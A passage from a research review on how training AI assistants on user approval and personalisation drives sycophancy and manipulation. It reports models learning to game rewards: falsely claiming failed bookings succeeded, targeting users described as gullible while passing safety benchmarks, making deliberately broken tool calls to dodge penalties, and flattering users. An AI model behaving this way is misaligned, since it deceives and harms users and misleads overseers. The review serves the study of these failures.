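They also prove a theorem for simple cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the original one. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. If the change lowers reward at first, the horizon only has to be longer.

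The obvious remedy is a short horizon, which does help. A system that gets credit for only one answer at a time gets none for annoying the teacher now to raise her fourth score. But a short horizon also hides long-term harm. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the user's trust later, so it scores best when only today's results count. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

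### Whose standard should count?

If changing the horizon cannot solve the problem, a better choice of who judges the system's actions might. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which version of the person does the judging.

| Objective | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
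| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores all their earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves little except inaction |
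| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, one step at a time | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward can favour changing the user, even though people often judge better in hindsight. Suppose the teacher, once pushed, looks back and gives the push itself 2 points. Pushing then earns 10 points over five turns, compared with 5 for not pushing, and 2 compared with 1 over a single turn, so a short horizon no longer protects her. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to final reward because people rate answers after reading them, so readers who are persuaded by an answer have already changed their minds when they score it.

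Initial reward would protect the teacher if the system learned her standard in January. If it first learned her standard in June, it would keep supplying one-sided answers, and if a public meeting then softened her views, the best policy could be to push her back towards where she was in June. An assistant judged by a person's original standard may also change that standard. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant that serves this ambition urges him to become one. He finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it.

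ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), the paper's own proposal, allows only influence that every version of the person would accept, and picks a policy that no other permitted policy improves on. For Bob this leaves only inaction, which seems right. But it would also rule out a course of therapy that a patient resents at the time but is later grateful for.

The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be very useful. Its simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The analysis also assumes that the system knows the person's standards and how they change. Developers have to estimate both, which makes the problem harder. Still, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and an assistant might too.

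*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far an assistant can shift a person's preferences, rather than relying on a perfect judge. It compares the person's preferences under the assistant with how they would have developed under some baseline, then caps both the total shift and the largest shift in a single step. A tight cap would rule out the push in the example. But the cap depends only on the size of the shift, so one strict enough to stop the teacher from moving towards a prejudice would also limit movement towards a better-informed view. Choosing the baseline is also difficult, because nobody can observe how the teacher's preferences would have developed without the assistant.

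### Which assistants have the incentive?

Learning from approval most clearly rewards an assistant for changing its user when developers train it on the sum of the user's reactions over many turns. An early answer then gets credit for approval that comes much later, as in the five-turn example.

Repeated retraining on ratings can create the incentive to change users even if each rating covers only one answer. Suppose a company compares two versions of its assistant by their user ratings over a month. A version that makes its users easier to please in the first week will get better ratings in the other three, and the company will keep it. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted. Collecting new ratings doesn't necessarily correct the problem, because users who have changed will ask for more of the kind of answers that changed them.

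Some companies already retrain this quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding assistant into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The model learned two ways to avoid low rewards without writing better code. Cursor was discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems, and argue that real users are harder to game than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. That argument is a good one for coding, because users can test whether the code works. The teacher has no comparable test of whether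 her opinion of the flats has got worse.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar training to personal assistants. A separate model uses the user's next message to rate the previous answer as good, bad or neutral, and extracts any correction the message contains. The system then updates the assistant's weights while the person keeps using it. With simulated users, the assistant took about ten sessions to match individual preferences. The score again depends on the reaction of someone who has just read the answer, so an answer that changes the reader can score higher because of that change.

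A fixed model that reads a user's profile has no incentive from approval to change the user, because that approval never changes its weights. It can still influence the user, since a model can write persuasively for a particular reader without having been rewarded for the result. A company could also give it other goals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually turns its own commercial or political aims into things the user wants. Keeping the weights fixed also does not remove habits the model learned earlier. If training on approval taught it to treat trusting people differently, a profile that describes the user as trusting could trigger that behaviour.

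### An experiment with exploitable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a model learns when some of its users are "gameable", meaning that they approve of harmful answers.

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and another language model played the user and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10.

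The researchers trained the model with an iterated version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO uses answers individually labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which rarely come in pairs. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model to make the top answers more likely and the bottom ones less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

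They built four environments, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for habits such as gambling, drinking or theft, and the model learned to give it. When a simulated pharmacist asked about selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, the model called her plan clever and advised her on keeping the inventory straight.
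- In booking tasks, the booking tool always failed, and users gave low ratings when the assistant admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- Some users asked whether to try something risky. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
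- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

At first, every user was gameable. To make the therapy chats more realistic, the researchers then mixed gameable users with others who rewarded sound advice. The assistant could see notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

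Even if only 2 per cent of users are gameable, they can strongly affect training because of how positive examples are selected. Only the top 6.25 per cent of conversations count as thumbs-up, so if gameable users give the highest ratings, they can supply almost a third of the positive examples. Treating the other 98 per cent of users well also doesn't reduce the approval the model receives.

An assistant can learn which users to target from details that look harmless to anyone reading their profiles. In a version with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could identify gameable users only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations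 with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

Standard evaluations mostly failed to detect this behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, one using quiz questions to which the user suggests an answer and the other using feedback on work the user claims to like or to have written. Scores often did not change even when every user in training was gameable, and the differences disappeared when only 2 per cent were. Asking the model directly did not reveal the behaviour either. It replied that recommending drug use was never excusable, although it recommended drug use when the notes described a gameable user.

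The researchers tried two kinds of remedy, the first of which was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats. They did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer relying on the benchmarks would have thought the model was safer.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. They tried four versions of the filter, including one with written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was best everywhere. In the booking tasks, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed much of this subtler behaviour, even though they had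 instructed it to treat hiding errors from the user as deception.

The model exploited standards that its simulated users already had, and the experiment did not show it learning to change those users. Williams and colleagues therefore called the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering". In the five-turn example, these users would have given one-sided answers 2 points from the start. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where a push that users disliked at first might have earned more approval later, but training was unstable and harm did not rise much above the level seen with one or two turns. The long-term strategy that the theory predicts did not emerge, and the researchers suspect, plausibly, that their training method was too weak.

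### Would real people reward the same behaviour?

The main objection to the experiment is that its users were played by language models, which rated every conversation and had vulnerabilities written by the researchers. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying such an assistant to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users give such feedback. They also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct.

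The reply is convincing against the claim that there are no people whose feedback can be gamed, since some people surely do reward an assistant for excusing their gambling. It is less convincing on whether the signal from these people would still be detectable in real feedback, where most people don't rate anything.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from Meta's AI chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. At Meta, they trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, the chatbot's "Love" reaction, which only about one message in a thousand received. They used this reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting models on real users. A moderate weight on Love raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent but lowered helpfulness scores by 4 per cent, while a heavier weight raised hearts by 28 per cent and lowered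 helpfulness by 16 per cent.

Users tended to leave hearts at the end of friendly conversations, and the heavily trained model learned to end conversations. It said "bye" about four times as often as the original model, sometimes in reply to gibberish. Very sparse feedback from real people was enough for the model to learn a behaviour associated with approval. But the behaviour was clumsy, and the same model used it with everyone. Han and colleagues did not measure whether any user's views or wishes had changed.

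In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both the training and the simulation. They brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier, and had them talk to four models without telling them which was which. One model had been fine-tuned on the pooled ratings of everyone in the dataset, and another had also learned a representation of each person from that person's own ratings. Both scored higher than the original model, but the personalised one beat the pooled one by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

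A language model rated the fine-tuned models half a point more sycophantic than the other two on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, though they valued specific answers about twice as much. Since the pooled and personalised models performed so similarly, most of what people liked came from training on approval in general, not from fitting the model to the individual.

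Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real people had. But when they held their own conversations, they picked the real person's favourite only 32 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Simulated users therefore seem to predict what a crowd rewards reasonably well, but not what one person does. This makes Williams and colleagues' evidence that training on approval favours pleasing answers more believable. It doesn't show how many real people resemble the gameable users in their experiment, or how easily a model could find them.

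Other follow-ups suggest that the problem extends beyond chatbots' ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. These audiences were also simulated, but *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment with real people in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose at least fivefold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. If people approve of advice that has misled them, training an assistant on their ratings will not teach it to stop misleading them.

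### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of approval training in a major product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI says it trains with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their relative weights shape the result. Each change in the update, including the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

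The company's usual tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users who had tried the model and seemed to like it. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

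OpenAI's account supports the claim that training on approval can make an assistant's answers worse. It gives no evidence that users changed their minds and doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Personalisation was at most a contributing factor, since OpenAI had no evidence that stored memories made the sycophancy worse in general.

OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly because it flattered people so widely that the company noticed the problem within days. If the model had flattered only 2 per cent of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the expert testers would probably have been among the other 98 per cent and missed the problem.

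OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before each launch, and to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when users' ratings are good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and soon tire of. But Carroll and colleagues' argument implies that measuring satisfaction over a longer period also rewards the assistant for changes in the user that take weeks to raise satisfaction. If the teacher has come to prefer one-sided answers by June, she will report that she is very satisfied, and her score will look the same as that of someone the assistant served well without changing their preferences.

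## Does knowing the user make an assistant more likely to agree?

In most experiments, giving a language model information about its user makes it agree with that user more often, including when the user is wrong. The effect ranges from no change to an increase of 45 percentage points, depending on the model, the kind of information and what the researchers count as agreement. These experiments did not test whether users believed the assistant's answers.

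Personalisation adds to a tendency that models can acquire in training, before they have any information about a particular user.

### When training increases agreement

Williams and colleagues showed that training on approval can teach a model to agree with its users. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They consider questions in which the user signals a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

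Before RLHF, the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. RLHF usually rewards high scores while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, this multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $p$ be the share of answers that agreed before RLHF, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. Then

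$$\text{increase in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

So agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If $\beta$ is small, this means agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

Suppose the retired teacher writes that the council has already approved the flats, which is false. Before RLHF, the model agrees with her 20 per cent of the time, and every answer that agrees with her scores 1 point more than every answer that corrects her. RLHF raises agreement to 40 per cent with $\beta = 1$ and to 65 per cent with $\beta = 2$. If the model had never agreed with her before RLHF, $p$ would be 0 and RLHF would leave agreement at 0.

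The reward gap comes from people's choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and under the Bradley–Terry formula it depends on the strength of their preferences as well as the direction. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1 per cent of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is then about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average, even though raters choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons.

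Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others.

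Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

For the teacher's question, the penalty is 1 point, which returns agreement to 20 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping agreement from rising, but they have not trained a model with it. To use it, developers would need to detect agreement reliably, including agreement by omission, and to know which of the user's beliefs are false. Even then, the penalty would only stop RLHF from increasing agreement, so the original 20 per cent would remain.

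Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asks the question rates the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. A company training a shared model can hire separate raters, but this isn't possible when an assistant learns from its own user's feedback.

### Do people reward flattery?

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people like flattery, so models trained on their ratings learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They first had to separate sycophancy from ordinary agreement. If the teacher correctly says the flats will bring more traffic, an assistant is right to agree with her.

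Their grader, a language model, therefore first gives the user's claim a label, such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, or a personal experience that nobody can check. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counts as *inappropriate agreement* if it fails to challenge a claim that needs challenging, even if it never says the user is right. An example is a letter drafted around a false claim.

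The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 test cases. In the other 24, it flagged an answer that the majority thought was fine. It therefore probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is, although this matters less when comparing two conditions.

The researchers applied the grader to three public collections of people's choices between answers:

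| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, for Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People slightly preferred the more agreeable answer, often with good reason. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap in favour of that answer was over 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4.1 points in Community Alignment. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or other people, the gap fell to 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred answers that pushed back. This suggests that raters don't simply reward flattery.

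Chatbot Arena is the exception, because its gap for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points, higher than its gap for valid facts. Its voters are real users comparing answers on an open site, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, though the datasets also differ in many other ways.

A small preference for agreement could still matter, because training can amplify it. A reward model trained on data in which people prefer agreement with true claims might also learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so their results don't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

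### Rubrics that reward agreement

Developers can also have a language model score answers against a written rubric. To test whether this encourages agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness and empathy, and asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

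They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with each rubric and with a second rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for their opposites. The difference, 2.95 points before rounding, had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10. In all 20 pairs, the model trained on the original value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained on its opposite. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. Training with a neutral rubric produced a rate of 37.9 per cent, so emphasising these values added only about 2 points.

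The researchers searched 3,602 values for ones likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 at random instead, some increased agreement and others reduced it. A well-meant rubric can therefore teach a model to agree too much, but this experiment gives little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

### A profile just before the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift to test personalisation. It is a set of 3,298 messages meant to get an assistant to agree with a false or distorted claim. Claude wrote each message in the voice of one of 953 fictional people. The messages vary in subject, stakes, pressure and how open the user seems to disagreement. Fourteen models answered them with and without information about the user.

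Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. All 14 models agreed more, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase depended on what the profile said.

The profile mattered less when it was further from the question. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding between them, agreement was only 2.42 points above the level with no added text. The unrelated text alone lowered agreement by 1.45 points. Without any profile, personal conversations raised agreement by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different person. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from having had any personal conversation, rather than from information about this user.

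The user's tone made a bigger difference than the profile did. When given no personal information, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14 per cent of those from users who seemed open to it.

These messages suited the profiles unusually well because Claude built each one around something in the person's background, such as professional expertise or political identity, that would make disagreement awkward. A real profile will often contain nothing relevant to the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the effect is likely to be smaller in ordinary use.

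### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people's conversations instead. Over two weeks, 38 students in the United States each asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole conversation or a memory profile that a model had written from it, and asked them for advice on ten everyday conflicts.

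The conflicts came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten conflicts, forum users had decided that the person asking had behaved badly. Jain and colleagues counted an answer as *agreement sycophancy* if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with the memory profile |
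|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Surprisingly, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. One likely reason is that only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. That instruction may account for much of the 45 points. Giving a model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of the user's own profile.

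Three models also became more sycophantic when the added text had nothing to do with the user. Jain and colleagues joined together random ChatGPT conversations about facts and writing tasks, and these raised agreement by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, that is close to the effect of the student's own conversation. Anyone who compared only answers with and without a user's history would have blamed personalisation for an effect that mostly came from a longer prompt. (Llama's figures are the least reliable, because long texts often made it produce gibberish. The researchers excluded 55 per cent of the unrelated texts and 38 per cent of the students' conversations for that model.)

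Jain and colleagues also measured *perspective sycophancy*, mirroring a user's viewpoint without necessarily endorsing it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini described possible government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to the student's conversation. The students rated how closely each answer matched their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, access to the conversation did not significantly change the ratings. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its answers scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing.

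So a model needs some information about people's politics to mirror them, but it can excuse their behaviour without any information about them. Mirroring is also harder to fault here, because the models had to pick one policy to describe, and if several are reasonable, choosing one the student might like is not obviously wrong.

### Advice and debate

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that information about the user can also make a model *less* accepting of what the user says. They gave nine models short descriptions of fictional users, with traits such as age, education and personality. A language model then compared each personalised answer with a generic answer to the same question, so a result of 50 per cent means no difference.

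When users asked for advice, personalised answers offered more emotional validation in about 65 per cent of comparisons and hedged more in about 69 per cent. But when users asked open-ended personal questions, the personalised answer was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27 per cent of comparisons. For example, if someone described as anxious asks how to stop colleagues from avoiding them, a personalised assistant might question whether the colleagues are avoiding them.

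The effect reversed in debates, where the model argued for a position and the user replied with strong disagreement. Personalised answers were more open to the user's view in 73 per cent of comparisons. In a test on one model, adding neutral text had no effect, but adding only the user's demographic details made the answer to a challenge more open in 84 per cent of comparisons.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the assistant's role, arguing that personal details help an adviser diagnose the problem but give a peer more reason to avoid conflict. This is plausible, but they did not test different roles on the same question. The advice and debate tests used different questions and different measures, and being "open" to an opponent's view may reflect politeness rather than agreement. A better test would present the same false claim to the same model, once as an adviser and once as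 a debating partner.

They also ran ten-round arguments between two copies of a Qwen model. Telling the defender about its opponent did not significantly change how often it abandoned its position. The defender did so more often when the opponent also drew on invented personal experience, but this changed the arguments themselves, which may simply have been more persuasive.

### What a memory leaves out

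*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI company Writer, reports that memory systems increased sycophancy 25-fold. The researchers built a benchmark called MIST from multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and morality. For each question, language models wrote a conversation in which the user argued for a wrong answer. The researchers then put the question to a model, giving it either the whole conversation or only what a commercial memory system had saved from it. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had got right without any context.

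On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6 per cent of the time with the whole conversation and 40.2 per cent with notes from a system called Mem0, which is the 25-fold increase. A rise of almost 39 points is serious, but the multiple is large partly because the first rate was so low. The effect was much weaker on science and medicine questions. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 5.7 to 41.2 per cent on moral questions, but only from 1.1 to 3.5 per cent on science and medicine.

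Bensal and colleagues trace most of the problem to how these systems decide what to save. On the moral questions, Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 short notes per conversation and tended to record what the user believed without the assistant's objections. Models that read its notes switched about equally often whether the earlier assistant had criticised the user's view (42.1 per cent) or supported it (43.7 per cent). With Zep, a system that keeps more of the assistant's side, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent. When the user had admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9 per cent.

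The teacher's assistant might spend ten minutes showing her that she had misread the traffic figures, then save only the note "User is worried that the flats will double traffic". A month later, that note would support the claim the assistant had corrected.

Memories can also improve answers. When the user had been right and the model wrong, the saved notes led the model to the correct answer in 87 per cent of moral cases with Mem0, and in 38 per cent of science and medicine cases. Models seem to give these notes a lot of weight whether or not they are true.

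Memory can increase sycophancy on factual questions more than MIST suggests. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests three models on factual questions with and without a memory that points to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the worst affected, had a sycophancy rate of 24.3 per cent without the memory and 52.3 per cent with it.

### Irrelevant details and fewer options

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present PRISK, a framework that tests for sycophancy and two other side effects. They gave 13 models a user profile, retrieved memories, both or neither, and scored the answers from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse side effects.

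The profile alone cut the sycophancy score by more than half in 11 of the 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 55.1 to 0.9. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in the profile, 94.8 per cent of the answers they tested switched sides, which is strong evidence that the models were following the preference itself.

*Irrelevant personalisation* means mentioning personal details unrelated to the question, such as the user's job in a maths problem. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding this fell from 100 to 12 when it had a user profile, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell only to 97.3. Retrieved memories caused much less irrelevant personalisation than profiles did. Profiles also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 per cent on standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge.

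*Preference narrowing* means leaving out options that would have been useful to the user. For 100 requests for advice, Wang and colleagues pooled the suggestions that models gave to 50 fictional users and marked which suggestions would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 offered 87.4 per cent of a user's useful options when it had no profile of the user and 34.2 per cent when it had one. The omissions varied with users' traits, such as gender, age and physical health. If the teacher asked how to influence the council's plan, an assistant that knew her age might suggest writing letters and leave out standing for election. The assistant would not have agreed with anything false, and she would have no way to see what it had left out.

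### Why the results differ so much

The studies disagree partly because they count different things:

| Study | What counts as sycophancy | Users | Effect of information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Not challenging a claim that needs it | Fictional | +7 points on average |
| Jain and colleagues | Not suggesting that a user at fault did anything wrong | Real students | From no significant change to +45 points |
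| Bensal and colleagues | Switching from the right answer to the user's wrong one | Fictional | +2 to +39 points in the cases above |
| Wang and colleagues | Drifting towards the user's preferences | Fictional and from Reddit | Score more than halved in 11 of 13 models |

A model's starting rate also limits how far that rate can rise. GPT 4.1 Mini already excused users in 73 per cent of Jain and colleagues' cases, so its rate could not have risen by more than 27 points. The starting rate also affects the fold increase. Gemini's 45-point rise is only a 2.5-fold increase, although it is larger in percentage points than the 25-fold increase in MIST.

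*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tests hard cases, using a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that make models fail. It counts a model as failing a case if any of three attempts is sycophantic. Under that rule, a model that failed 70 per cent of the time on independent attempts would get a failure rate of 97 per cent. The median across the 18 models tested was about 98 per cent, while GPT-5.2's rate was 59 per cent. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a typical user would get a sycophantic answer.

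Using fictional users may exaggerate the effects, because their profiles are tidier than real ones. But this cannot fully explain the large effects, since one of the largest came from real students in Jain and colleagues' study.

Three studies used disputes from "Am I the Asshole" and reached different results. Jain and colleagues found increases in agreement of up to 45 points. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly sided with the user 67.5 per cent of the time without a profile, and that a profile added 19.5 points. Kelley and Riedl found no consistent change in how models assigned blame. They gave the models a random description of the user with no instruction about how to use it, while Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise. The models and measures also differed, but the results suggest that telling a model to use a profile may matter as much as what the profile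 contains.

### Keeping the benefits of memory

Removing memories reduces sycophancy, but it also takes away useful information. Pulipaka and colleagues tested passing on only the memories whose wording was closely related to the question. With a strict threshold, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories properly rose from 20 to 97 per cent. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss from removing every memory. In the same paper, a filter that selected which memories to pass on was a better compromise, because it kept considerably more accuracy and still lowered sycophancy on factual questions in every model tested.

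Improving an assistant's notes about the user may be a more promising way to reduce sycophancy than keeping fewer notes. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, whose sycophancy rate on the moral questions was initially 41 per cent. Warning the model that memories may contain misconceptions lowered the rate to 26.5 per cent. Saving the assistant's side of the conversation as well lowered it to 20.3 per cent, though the notes often mixed up who had said what. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of the conversation lowered it to 12.8 per cent and slightly improved the model's recall of facts from long conversations. The summaries could not resolve contradictions between old and new conversations, so they might work less well after months of use.

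Wang and colleagues asked models to consider, before answering, whether the user's profile and memories were necessary. This largely eliminated irrelevant personalisation in Claude Haiku 4.5, raising its score from 15.6 to 91. It helped less with sycophancy, where Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 14.9 to 34, far below the 99.8 it scored with no information about the user.

Jain and colleagues suggest letting users control how much an assistant personalises, and showing which memories it used for each answer. They also suggest that an assistant could compare its answer with one written without any context, and offer another perspective if the comparison shows that it has become too agreeable. This would catch agreement that personalisation adds, but not agreement that also appears in the answer written without context.

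Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose withholding profiles when a question calls for correction or disagreement. The system must then recognise such questions before it answers them, but many requests mix taste with fact. When the teacher asks for another letter about the flats, the same saved note may contain both her preference for short letters, which is useful, and her mistaken belief about the traffic figures.

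## Can an agreeable assistant change what a person believes?

An agreeable assistant can make people more certain of what they already think. Experiments have found this with political opinions, personal quarrels and a number puzzle. The evidence that agreement changes people's opinions is much weaker, and an assistant that argues back may change them more often.

Even without a view of its own, an agreeable assistant can change what a user believes just by restating her guess in a form that she mistakes for independent evidence.

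### Counting an echo as evidence

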